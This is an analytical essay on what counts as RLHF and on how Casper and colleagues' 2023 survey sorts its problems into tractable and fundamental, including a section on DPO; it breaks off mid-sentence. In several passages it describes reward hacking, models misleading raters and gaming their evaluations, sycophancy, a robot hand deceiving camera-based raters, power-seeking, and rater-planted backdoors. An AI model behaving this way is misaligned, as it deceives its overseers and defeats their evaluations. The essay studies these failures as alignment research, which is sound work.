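# What counts as RLHF when its limitations are called fundamental

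## How RLHF works and why its definition decides which limits are fundamental

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to increase it. Somebody has to write the formula for the reward beforehand, but nobody can do this for many goals, such as giving a helpful or tactful answer. Most people can still compare two answers and pick the better one, and RLHF builds its reward from such comparisons. The technique became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one component of "post-training", which covers everything done to a language model after its initial training on web text.

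Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed the known problems with RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They called some of these problems fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would require a method that is no longer RLHF. Whether a problem is fundamental in this sense depends on what counts as RLHF, and researchers define it differently.

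### The three steps

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, uses an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In the example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The person rating the answers preferred the second.

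The first step is to collect many such judgments. Casper and colleagues model it with a feedback function:

$$z_i = f(\mathcal{H}, e_i, \epsilon_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the $i$-th example put before the rater, in this case the prompt with its two answers. $\mathcal{H}$ is the human rater, $\epsilon_i$ is random noise such as a lapse of attention, and $z_i$ is the feedback, in this case "the second answer is better". The feedback is noisy in practice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model whose training recipe ChatGPT largely reused. It reports that about 40 contractors supplied the data and that the raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters ranked four to nine answers at once, which gathers comparisons efficiently because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs.

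In the second step, developers fit a reward model, a separate model that predicts the rater's judgment. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, compares the task to predicting how many stars a customer gave from the text of the review. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

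$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$ (for "winner"), the other is $y_l$, and $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

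where $D$ is the dataset of comparisons and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. If the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points above the Zuma answer, it gives the rater's actual choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss on this pair is 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the probability falls to 0.12 and the loss rises to 2.13. Only differences count. Adding ten points to every answer would change nothing, so the scores have no meaning as absolute amounts of quality.

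The third step is the reinforcement learning. The chatbot, which in this role goes by the name of the policy and the symbol $\pi$, generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. The objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

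Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ gives the policy's probabilities for the possible answers to prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is normally the chatbot after developers have fine-tuned it on sample answers but before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference (it is zero if the two are identical), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

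The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. An algorithm that searches hard for high scores will find answers that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models trained this way often produce nonsense.

How much $\beta$ matters is easy to see from the exact solution of the objective, which Liu and colleagues derive:

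$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the chatbot was at first equally likely to give either answer about South Africa, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer two points higher. The optimal policy then gives that answer about seven times as often as the other when $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times as often when $\beta = 0.5$. If the reward model instead scored the wrong answer two points higher, the policy would favor the wrong answer by the same ratios.

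No human being scores anything during the third step. The roughly 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it in training InstructGPT carried no human labels at all, and the reward came entirely from a model. The "human" in the name therefore refers to where the labels of the first step came from. (Developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy, but the division of labour stays the same.)

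### Five changes to the pipeline

Researchers have altered this pipeline in many ways. Five of the alterations matter for the question of what RLHF can and cannot overcome.

- AI feedback, or RLAIF, has an AI model supply some or all of the evaluations. It changes who does the labelling in the first step, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses that the optimisation objective stays as it was.
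- Debate has two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, whose verdict is the training signal. The judge in the first step now assesses arguments as well as, or in place of, the answer itself. The third step changes too, since the policy trains against an opponent: *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a zero-sum game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.
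- Process supervision asks for an evaluation of each step of a solution and not only of its final result. This changes the unit of feedback in the first step, and in the second step the reward model learns to score partial solutions.
- Expert-assisted raters are specialists, or people who work with specialists, better tools or more time. Only $\mathcal{H}$ and the conditions of the judgment change, all within the first step.
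- Verifiable rewards come from a checker, such as a unit test for a program or an answer key for a sum. The checker replaces the first two steps, often with a bare 1 or 0, and the third step remains.

All but the last of these keep a person or system that judges outputs, and they mainly change the first step. So the dispute over what counts as RLHF is mostly about the feedback function: who may take the place of $\mathcal{H}$, what they may look at, and how much help they may have. Everyday usage does not settle the dispute because, as Lambert observes, "RLHF" has become a loose name for several overlapping approaches.

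### Why a wider definition gives a shorter list

The dependence on definitions can be made exact. Treat a method as a class of procedures, where a procedure is one complete way of training a model: these raters, this form of feedback, this reward model, this algorithm. Call a limitation fundamental to the class if every procedure in the class has it. Write $F(A)$ for the set of limitations that are fundamental to class $A$. Then

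$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; F(B) \subseteq F(A)$$

If every procedure in the wide class $B$ has a certain problem, then so does every procedure in the narrow class $A$, because $B$ contains $A$. The reverse does not follow, because $B$ may contain a procedure outside $A$ that doesn't have the problem. Widening a definition can therefore remove items from the list of fundamental limitations or leave the list unchanged, but cannot add any.

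The word "fundamental" stops being useful if RLHF is defined too narrowly or too broadly. If RLHF means only the InstructGPT training run, with its 40 contractors and the particular instructions they received, then every flaw of that run is fundamental, even one rater's momentary carelessness. Hardly any flaw is fundamental if RLHF includes every possible way of training a model. A useful definition lies somewhere between the two and needs a reason for where it draws the line.

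One procedure that overcomes a limitation is enough to show that the limitation is not fundamental. A record of failed attempts is not enough to show that it is fundamental, because that requires an argument that also covers procedures nobody has tried yet.

An argument can go wrong by applying a conclusion about the narrow class to the wide one. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, extends the limits that Casper and colleagues found in RLHF to all preference-based training, including Constitutional AI, a form of AI feedback in which a model compares answers using written principles. Classing Constitutional AI as preference-based training does not show that it shares those limits. The paper does argue separately for one of them, on the grounds that any method that rewards approval will reward deception whenever deception wins approval. That reason may well hold for AI judges,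 since it requires only that the evaluator can be deceived. But a limit that rests on the bounds of human intelligence needs a new argument before anyone applies it to an AI judge.

A chatbot produces two forty-page proofs of the same theorem, in ordinary prose that no proof checker can read. One is valid, and the other has a gap on page 31. The rater is careful and has a week, but cannot follow either proof past the opening pages, and so picks the flawed one because it reads better. The reward model learns to score fluent writing highly, and the policy becomes more fluent. Hiring ten more raters of the same ability would not help much, because they would tend to make the same mistake. Casper and colleagues class this problem as fundamental because human cognitive capacity is limited.

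An AI critic, a model that reads both proofs, could help the rater by reporting that the argument on page 31 assumes a function is continuous when nothing earlier has established it. The rater may be able to check that one point. Whether such critics would help enough, across enough proofs, to make the labels reliable is an empirical question. If they did, people who agreed about the rater, the critic, the proofs and the error rates could still disagree about whether the problem was fundamental, because they define RLHF differently. Someone who counts the assisted rater as a human giving feedback will conclude that the problem was tractable, because a procedure within RLHF overcame it, while someone who takes RLHF to mean unaided human evaluation will conclude that it was fundamental, because overcoming it took a different method.

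The formalism allows either reading. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues offer an improved feedback function with an extra term for what the rater sees, which may include more than the model's output. We could count the critic's report under that term and leave $\mathcal{H}$ unchanged, or we could equally say that the judgment now comes from a person and a machine together. If the critic does not help, the choice does not affect the verdict in this case, because including a procedure that still has the problem does not remove it from the list of fundamental limitations.

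The definition of RLHF matters in practice because the 2023 survey gives developers advice about problems it calls fundamental. It recommends that they either avoid these problems by not using RLHF or compensate for them with other safety measures. A developer who defines RLHF narrowly may switch to AI feedback and assume the problem is solved. Whether that is wise depends on whether AI feedback has the same problem, which developers can't tell from the label "fundamental".

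### Limitations that a new method inherits

A passed-on limitation is one that persists, perhaps in another form, in the method adopted to escape it. In the proof example, the critic may miss the gap or report one that isn't there, and the rater who couldn't check the proof may be unable to check the critic either. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the corresponding problem with AI feedback a recursive alignment issue, because the developer now has to align the evaluator as well.

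When AI feedback replaces human feedback, a change in the kind of error can matter as much as the fact that error persists. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reports a common description of human feedback as noisy but low in bias, and of AI feedback as consistent but high in bias. If human errors are random and average to zero, collecting more ratings brings their average closer to the true value, whereas a constant error in AI ratings remains however many are collected. But this description probably understates human bias. If raters cannot follow the proofs they are judging and all favour the fluent one, they share an error that more ratings will not remove, so switching to an AI judge on hard tasks may replace one bias with another.

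Calling a limitation fundamental is a claim about a whole class of procedures, which is different from saying that it was passed on from an old method to its replacement. The two are connected, though, because a fundamental limitation stays fundamental under a wider definition of RLHF if every procedure the definition adds also has it.

### Three definitions

Three definitions are in use. The narrow definition, essentially the one Casper and colleagues use, is that RLHF consists of human evaluation of outputs, a reward model fitted to those evaluations, and reinforcement learning against that model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) limits its scope in a similar way but concedes that the field's terms have no agreed meaning. The overseer definition counts any training on the judgments of a human overseer, including one helped by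 AI. The family definition groups human, AI and mixed feedback into one class of methods, which another survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), calls RLxF, where x stands for a blend of AI and humans. The rater with the AI critic falls outside a strict reading of the narrow definition but fits the other two. An AI judge that replaces the rater fits only the family definition.

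## How the 2023 survey sorted RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental

In a 2023 survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF and label each one tractable or fundamental. They call a problem tractable if developers could reasonably address it within RLHF by using better methods, and fundamental if overcoming it takes a method other than RLHF. They add in a footnote that the distinction is soft and that some of the problems are marginal. In Appendix B, they label 13 problems tractable and 10 fundamental, and explain each label, usually in a sentence or two.

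### The 23 problems

Six of the tractable problems concern the people who give feedback and the material they judge. Developers may hire raters who do not represent the public. About half of OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and about half were aged 25 to 34. Some raters have harmful opinions. A malicious rater can plant a backdoor by preferring bad behaviour whenever a certain phrase appears. Raters also make careless mistakes, and they may not see all the information they need. The conversations they rate may also differ from those the chatbot has in use.

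The other seven arise later in the pipeline. Reward models are difficult and expensive to evaluate. Reinforcement learning is unstable, attackers can find inputs that make the finished policy misbehave, biases from the web text used in pretraining remain, and training narrows the variety of outputs (mode collapse). Two more problems come from training the reward model and the policy together. If raters see only the current policy's outputs, answers that the reward model underrates will disappear from the data, and the raters can't correct the mistake. Developers must also decide how often to collect fresh labels. If they wait too long, the policy drifts toward outputs that the reward model has never learned to score.

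These are the ten fundamental problems, with the reasons from Appendix B:

| Fundamental problem | Reason in Appendix B |
|---|---|
| People cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity are limited |
| A model can mislead people and so game their evaluations | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially when a policy is optimising against it |
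| Better feedback data costs more | Diverse, high-quality examples take more effort to obtain |
| More informative kinds of feedback are less efficient | Richer annotations take more effort |
| A reward function represents one person's values poorly | No model captures context perfectly, and values may not fit a reward function at all |
| A single reward function cannot represent a diverse society | This is a limitation of AI alignment in general |
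| A reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels | A finite sample cannot perfectly represent an infinite range of cases, and deployment differs from training |
| Optimising for an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking | Reward hacking is always possible if the reward model is imperfect |
| A policy can do badly in deployment even if all its training rewards were correct | Finite samples and differences in deployment, as for reward models |
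| Optimal reinforcement-learning agents tend to seek power | Power is useful to agents as a means |

One version of the survey's main text classes the poor generalisation of reward models as tractable, which would make the count 14 tractable problems and 9 fundamental ones. Appendix B classes it as fundamental.

### Reasons of different kinds

Casper and colleagues put different kinds of problems on one list, as does *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author would prefer two or three main problems and admits to grouping together problems with different underlying mechanisms. In the survey, this mixture affects what "fundamental" means.

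Two of the ten reasons are about human ability. Casper and colleagues argue that people would judge performance on difficult tasks poorly even with perfect information and plenty of time. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which raters missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries despite unlimited time to find them. They expect the problem to be worse with superhuman models, because the ways people misjudge such systems are very hard to model. They conclude that solving it would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does". Their criterion requires the solutions to all ten problems to lie outside RLHF, but they state this outright only for this one.

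The other human weakness is that people can be misled. Raters record what they approve of, which may not be good for them. A chatbot that sounds confident tends to win approval even when it is wrong, so training can reward it for sounding confident. The survey's only stated reason for calling this problem fundamental is that human fallibility will never go away entirely. That is probably true, but it is also true of any system in which a person has the last word, including many that nobody would call RLHF.

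Then there are two trade-offs, and both come down to effort. A team with 100 hours of rater time can collect 1,200 comparisons at five minutes each, or 200 comparisons of long conversations at half an hour each. A bigger budget raises both numbers, but the team still has to choose. The form of the feedback poses a similar choice. Comparisons are quick to make, but they leave out how strongly the rater prefers one answer. Casper and colleagues give an example in which a rater always values outputs of type A at 1. For outputs of type B, the rater recognises a value of 10 in 40% of cases and overlooks it in the other 60%, scoring those at 0. In comparisons this rater will choose A 60% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry reward model will put A ahead:

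$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

Yet B is worth $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ on average by the rater's own valuations, while A is worth only 1. Numerical scores would show this difference, but people find scores harder to give than comparisons and agree with one another less when scoring.

Another pair of problems comes from finite data. Many different patterns can fit the same set of labelled examples, so a reward model may learn the wrong one even if every label is correct. Similarly, a policy may learn to pursue something that always coincided with the intended goal during training, instead of the goal itself. In one scenario the survey mentions, a system trained with RLHF ends up pursuing the reward mechanism. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite sample perfectly represents an infinite range of inputs and that deployment conditions always differ from training conditions,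 which is equally true for a spam filter.

Reward hacking and power-seeking are both consequences of optimisation. Casper and colleagues support the claim about reward hacking by citing a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that, under mild conditions, it should be expected by default. They explain power-seeking in one short sentence, on the grounds that power is instrumentally useful for agents. The main text adds the example of a question-answering chatbot with an incentive to influence users so as to avoid conversations on challenging topics. Neither reason depends on human feedback, because a reward written by hand can also be imperfect, and power is just as useful to an agent that optimises it.

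The remaining two problems concern values. One person's preferences depend on context and change over time, and Casper and colleagues doubt that a reward function can represent them fully. Different people also disagree with one another. In the studies they review, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time, and current methods mostly treat the disagreement as noise. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A on a contested question and 40% prefer answer B. The reward model will score A higher by 0.41, just as it did for the single rater who kept overlooking the merits of B, because both cases produce the same comparisons.

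Optimisation then magnifies the majority. If the reference policy gave the two answers equally often, the solution quoted in the previous section implies that, with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would favour A over B by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln 1.5}{0.1}\right) = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

So 40% of the raters prefer B, but the policy gives it less than 2% of the time.

### Problems that no method overcomes

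Several of these reasons also apply to methods unrelated to RLHF, which creates a difficulty for the criterion. A problem that no method can overcome trivially qualifies as fundamental, because no form of RLHF can overcome it. But it is misleading to say that overcoming it would require a different method, since no method would work. For example, data would still be finite if a developer replaced RLHF with something else.

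Casper and colleagues note that many of the problems are not unique to RLHF, and they warn that this may make it hard to find other safety methods that fail in different ways. They also group the problems by origin. Some are rather specific to RLHF, some belong to machine learning generally, and some belong to the whole project of aligning AI. Their examples of problems specific to RLHF are the two that come from training the reward model and the policy together, and they class both as tractable. Their example from alignment as a whole is the choice of whose values to encode, which they class as fundamental. A "fundamental limitation of RLHF" in their list is therefore not necessarily peculiar to RLHF.

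For most of the 13 problems labeled "tractable", the appendix only names a direction for further work. Casper and colleagues call unstable training tractable, for instance, because they expect "advancements in RL methodology" to help. That forecast may well be right, but it isn't the same kind of evidence as a working procedure.

### Hard cases

Appendix B describes five of the 23 problems as marginal. The survey labels two of these tractable, human error and adversarial weakness. The other three, which it labels fundamental, are the difficulty of representing one person's values, the poor generalisation of reward models, and the failure of policies in deployment.

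Casper and colleagues concede that nobody can eliminate raters' careless mistakes, but they call these mistakes tractable because better working conditions and quality checks can address them. They call the problem of misled raters fundamental, although they start from almost the same premise, that nobody can fully overcome human fallibility.

This can reasonably be defended, but only up to a point. Polling more raters corrects for random mistakes. If each rater is right 80% of the time and they err independently, a majority of nine will be right 98% of the time. But a policy trained to win approval may find mistakes that most raters share, and polling more of them won't correct those. The survey notes, however, that simple mistakes can also be correlated. For example, raters who have to pick text that meets certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers. And once an error has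 reached the reward model, the policy can exploit it whether it came from carelessness or deception.

Casper and colleagues call adversarial weakness tractable, which is a stranger choice. People keep finding prompts that get around chatbots' safety training, and even policies with superhuman skill can fail catastrophically against opponents designed to exploit them. One remedy would be certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a specified kind will succeed, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this has "empirically been intractable" against practical threats. They classify the problem as tractable because robust optimisation techniques can address it, by which they presumably mean reduce it. But better sampling can also reduce the problems of finite data, which they call fundamental.

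The survey also treats cost inconsistently. It classes collecting good feedback as a fundamental problem because it takes more effort. It calls evaluating a reward model "difficult and expensive", but classes this problem as tractable because developers can carry out "thorough and expensive evaluations". In both cases, the remedy is to spend more. One could reply that the problem with feedback is the trade-off between effort and quality, which no budget removes. But a developer with a finite budget also has to weigh evaluating reward models against other uses of the money.

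Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, comes up under three headings: raters' harmful opinions, which the survey classes as tractable, and misled raters and power-seeking, which it classes as fundamental. A developer who finds a sycophantic chatbot therefore can't tell from the sycophancy alone which kind of problem it is. Choosing better raters might stop the chatbot from pandering to prejudice, but training would still reward it for pleasing whoever was rating it. Because the headings overlap, I would not read much into the number ten.

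A tractable problem can also become a fundamental one as tasks get harder. In one experiment the survey describes, raters used two-dimensional images to judge whether a robotic hand was grasping an object. The policy learned to move the hand between the camera and the object instead of to the object, and the raters could not tell the difference. Casper and colleagues class this problem as tractable because developers can show raters everything the policy observes. A second camera might be enough for a robotic hand. But a rater judging a 50,000-line program may already have all the information and be unable to take it in, and the problem is then the fundamental one that people cannot judge difficult tasks.

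The label "fundamental" fits worst for the problem of diverse values. Casper and colleagues call this problem fundamental but say it is a limitation of AI alignment in general, not a fundamental limitation of RLHF. They discuss partial remedies, such as modelling raters separately or tuning a model to each individual. They also compare the situation to democracy, which generally fails to reconcile everyone's preferences but tends to be more acceptable than less democratic alternatives. As they word the problem, a *single* reward function cannot represent a diverse society, so a developer might overcome it by using several. That still could not align one system with groups that want incompatible things.

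### Where RLHF ends and what "overcome" means

The criterion combines two questions. One is which methods count as RLHF, and the other is how much of a problem has to go before anyone has overcome it. The set $F(A)$ in the previous section left out the second question by assuming that a procedure either has a limitation or doesn't. To separate the two, let $s_\ell(p)$ be the severity of limitation $\ell$ under procedure $p$, where 0 means that the limitation is absent, and let $\tau$ be the greatest severity that still counts as "overcome". Then

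$$F_\tau(A) = \{\,\ell : s_\ell(p) > \tau \ \text{ for every } p \in A\,\}$$

$A$ determines what counts as RLHF, and $\tau$ determines what counts as overcoming a problem. Widening $A$ or raising $\tau$ can only shorten the list of fundamental limitations or leave it unchanged.

Suppose carelessness spoils 10% of the labels, and the best quality control available within RLHF reduces this to 2%. Carelessness is then a fundamental limitation if overcoming it means eliminating it, so that $\tau = 0$, but it is tractable if we can accept 5%. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the problem is fundamental while using the same definition of RLHF.

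For all five marginal problems, Casper and colleagues indicate both that better practice would help and that it has not solved, or cannot solve, the problem completely. They accept help as enough to call human error and adversarial weakness tractable, but they require a complete solution for the other three, which they call fundamental. Requiring complete solutions throughout would make at least 12 of the 23 problems fundamental, while accepting substantial help throughout would reduce that number to at most 7.

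One sentence, which appears in both Section 3 and Appendix B of the September 2023 preprint, makes it harder to tell which standard Casper and colleagues intended. They first grant that improvements to RLHF can alleviate many of the fundamental problems, and end with the words "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". Taken literally, that contradicts the criterion. The most likely explanation is a missing "not", because the sentence opens with "although", which makes little sense otherwise, and in the next sentence they conclude that developers should avoid these problems or compensate for them. In Section 6, they write that RLHF cannot fully solve them. Casper also wrote, in a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that some problems with RLHF "cannot fully be solved".

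If that reading is right, the intended standard is a complete solution, and human error belongs on the fundamental list after all. The label would also be less alarming than it sounds, because a problem could be fundamental in this sense even if good practice within RLHF made it rare and mild. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system would want to know how rare and how mild the problem is, which can't be learned from the label.

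### Methods that the survey does not place

The boundary of RLHF matters most for the problem of difficult tasks, because that is the problem whose solution Casper and colleagues tie to leaving RLHF behind. It is unclear whether AI assistance, debate and process supervision count as leaving it behind. Casper and colleagues discuss all three in Section 4.2, among methods that "can replace or combine with parts of the RLHF pipeline". Whether a method still counts as RLHF might depend on whether it replaces a part or combines with the existing ones, and they don't say which of these each method does.

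Casper and colleagues' passage on AI assistance covers tools that help a person give feedback, prompts that automate the feedback, debate, and recursive reward modelling, in which people evaluate a new system with the help of systems they have already trained. In some of these a person makes the final judgment, and in others a machine does. They observe that even AI-generated feedback depends on people, who control the prompts and produced the data that the AI learned from. This could be an argument for counting it as human feedback, but they do not make that argument. They conclude that AI feedback cannot be a complete solution to alignment, since the evaluator needs aligning too.

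In a short paragraph, Casper and colleagues present process supervision as a response to the difficulty of supervising multi-step procedures, for which rewards can be very sparse, and they cite work on mathematical problems. They do not discuss whether judging steps is still judging outputs in the sense their definition requires.

Other parts of the survey give some clues about what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that train a policy on people's written comments without a reward model, yet they discuss those methods in Section 4.2, so a method discussed there isn't necessarily a form of RLHF. Better selection and training of raters must count as RLHF, since that is their reason for calling biased raters a tractable problem, and hiring specialists presumably counts too. In Appendix A, the example of extra help for a rater is interpretability tools, which show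 some of what happens inside a model.

Section 4.2 of the survey includes debate among the ways to address RLHF's challenges. In the discussion, however, Casper and colleagues treat debate as a further problem. They quote Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that popularised RLHF, who called the method a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on "more challenging alignment problems", and they give debate as an example of such a problem. If debate enabled people to judge difficult tasks reliably, the survey would therefore support calling the problem of judging those tasks either tractable or fundamental, as it does for the rater with the AI critic.

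## The narrow definition: human labels, a learned reward model and reinforcement learning

Casper and colleagues define RLHF narrowly, requiring three connected processes: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. They therefore exclude methods that lack any of the three, such as training on written comments without a reward model.

This definition requires a specific pipeline but allows various forms of feedback. Comparisons, numerical scores, class labels and corrections all qualify, and so would written comments if developers fitted a reward model to them. It is less clear whether the policy has to be optimised with reinforcement learning. The short definition mentions only policy optimisation, but the formal description specifies reinforcement learning. Casper and colleagues also describe some supervised methods as "competitive with RLHF", which suggests that they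 don't count those methods as RLHF.

Kaufmann and colleagues limit their survey in a similar way. They cover methods in which a learned reward model is the only source of information about the objective and human feedback is the only source of truth about it. This excludes systems in which human advice supplements a predefined reward. People must give the feedback interactively during training, which excludes learning from recorded demonstrations. Training must also be able to continue while the person is away, so a robot that waits for feedback after every action does not qualify. They describe AI feedback as an alternative to RLHF.

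However, these are criteria for inclusion in a survey. Kaufmann and colleagues define RLHF itself more broadly, as any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement-learning agent. They call training a policy directly on human feedback "RLHF without reward learning" and mostly leave it out of their survey. Casper and colleagues' definition excludes it from RLHF altogether. The two surveys therefore cover much the same methods, but their definitions differ on whether a method with no reward model is RLHF.

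The term's history partly supports the stricter usage. The 2017 paper that popularised RLHF used an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people now tend to associate "RLHF" with reward models and the older name with optimising a policy directly, but they also find plenty of conflicting usage.

### The case for a narrow definition

The main advantage of the narrow definition is that an outsider can check it against a training recipe. A method qualifies if people evaluated the model's outputs, the developers fit a reward model to those evaluations, and they trained the policy against that reward model with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT meets all three conditions. Casper and colleagues also propose a list of facts that companies should disclose to auditors, and its technical items follow the same steps: how the company chose its evaluators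 and what feedback they gave, which loss function it used for the reward model and how it tested the result, and how it evaluated the policy. An auditor with those documents could tell whether the company used RLHF. It would be much harder to establish from documents whether a person who skimmed an AI-written summary had provided real oversight.

A fixed definition also makes claims about RLHF falsifiable. Suppose a critic claims that RLHF cannot teach a model to write valid proofs that its raters are unable to follow. A single successful training run with the three components would refute this. But if the critic can reply that the resulting system is "no longer really RLHF", nothing could refute the claim. Defenders can make their own claims unfalsifiable too, by extending the name to whatever method eventually works.

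This second kind of cheating is tempting because the field has changed so much. Lambert recalls that RLHF accounted for much of the interest in post-training in early 2023, whereas it is now one part of post-training. The other main parts are instruction tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model trained with all of them may be excellent at mathematics because its attempts were graded against an answer key. If the whole process is called RLHF, the model's success looks like evidence that human ratings work on hard problems.

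Requiring a separate reward model separates methods that differ in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that developers can evaluate a reward model by itself before they train anything against it. They can also use it to score outputs that no person has labelled, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

The price of a narrow definition is that each entry on the list of fundamental limitations says less, because it rules out fewer procedures.

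### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, is the hardest case for the narrow definition. It trains a policy on the same human comparisons as RLHF, but without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, it caught on that autumn, once developers found that it needed a lower learning rate, and variants multiplied through 2024.

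DPO starts from the objective that RLHF maximises, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For a single prompt $x$, we can rewrite that objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(x,y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;=\; \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

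The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy, as the first section stated without proof. Liu and colleagues then show how to solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Nobody could compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

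$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO's loss is the one RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in place of the score. One could therefore argue that DPO keeps the reward model and drops only the reinforcement learning. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes DPO as training a reward model, with the finished policy as a by-product.

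The two methods reach the same policy only if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the comparisons cover all the answers the policy might give, and the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A real neural network is not that flexible. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines how this limit affects the equivalence and proposes a modified algorithm, AuxDPO, to recover the performance of the two-stage method. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent the structure of people's preferences well, and that a separate reward model can be better when data are scarce or the assumptions are wrong.

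Researchers do not agree on whether DPO is RLHF. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) calls it a typical RLHF technique, while *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) calls it an alternative to RLHF. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a paper about the limits of RLHF, lists DPO among RLHF methods even though it describes DPO as having no reward model. Casper and colleagues mention DPO only in passing, among supervised methods that use "feedback provided by the reward model". That description is loose, since DPO has no separate reward model, but they evidently regard DPO as a way to complement or replace reinforcement learning.

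### Which limitations DPO escapes

If DPO is not RLHF, a developer could respond to the survey's ten fundamental limitations by switching to DPO, but six of them would remain. Those six come from the labels or from the assumption that a single score explains them. People would still struggle to judge performance on difficult tasks, and answers that sound confident but are wrong would still mislead them. Good labels would cost just as much, and richer feedback would take just as much effort. The policy would still represent both one person's values and those of a diverse society on a single scale of better and worse.

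The previous section gave an example in which 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, the reference policy gives the two equally often, and $\beta=0.1$. RLHF then favours A by a factor of 58. DPO reaches its lowest loss when the predicted chance of preferring A is 0.6, which requires

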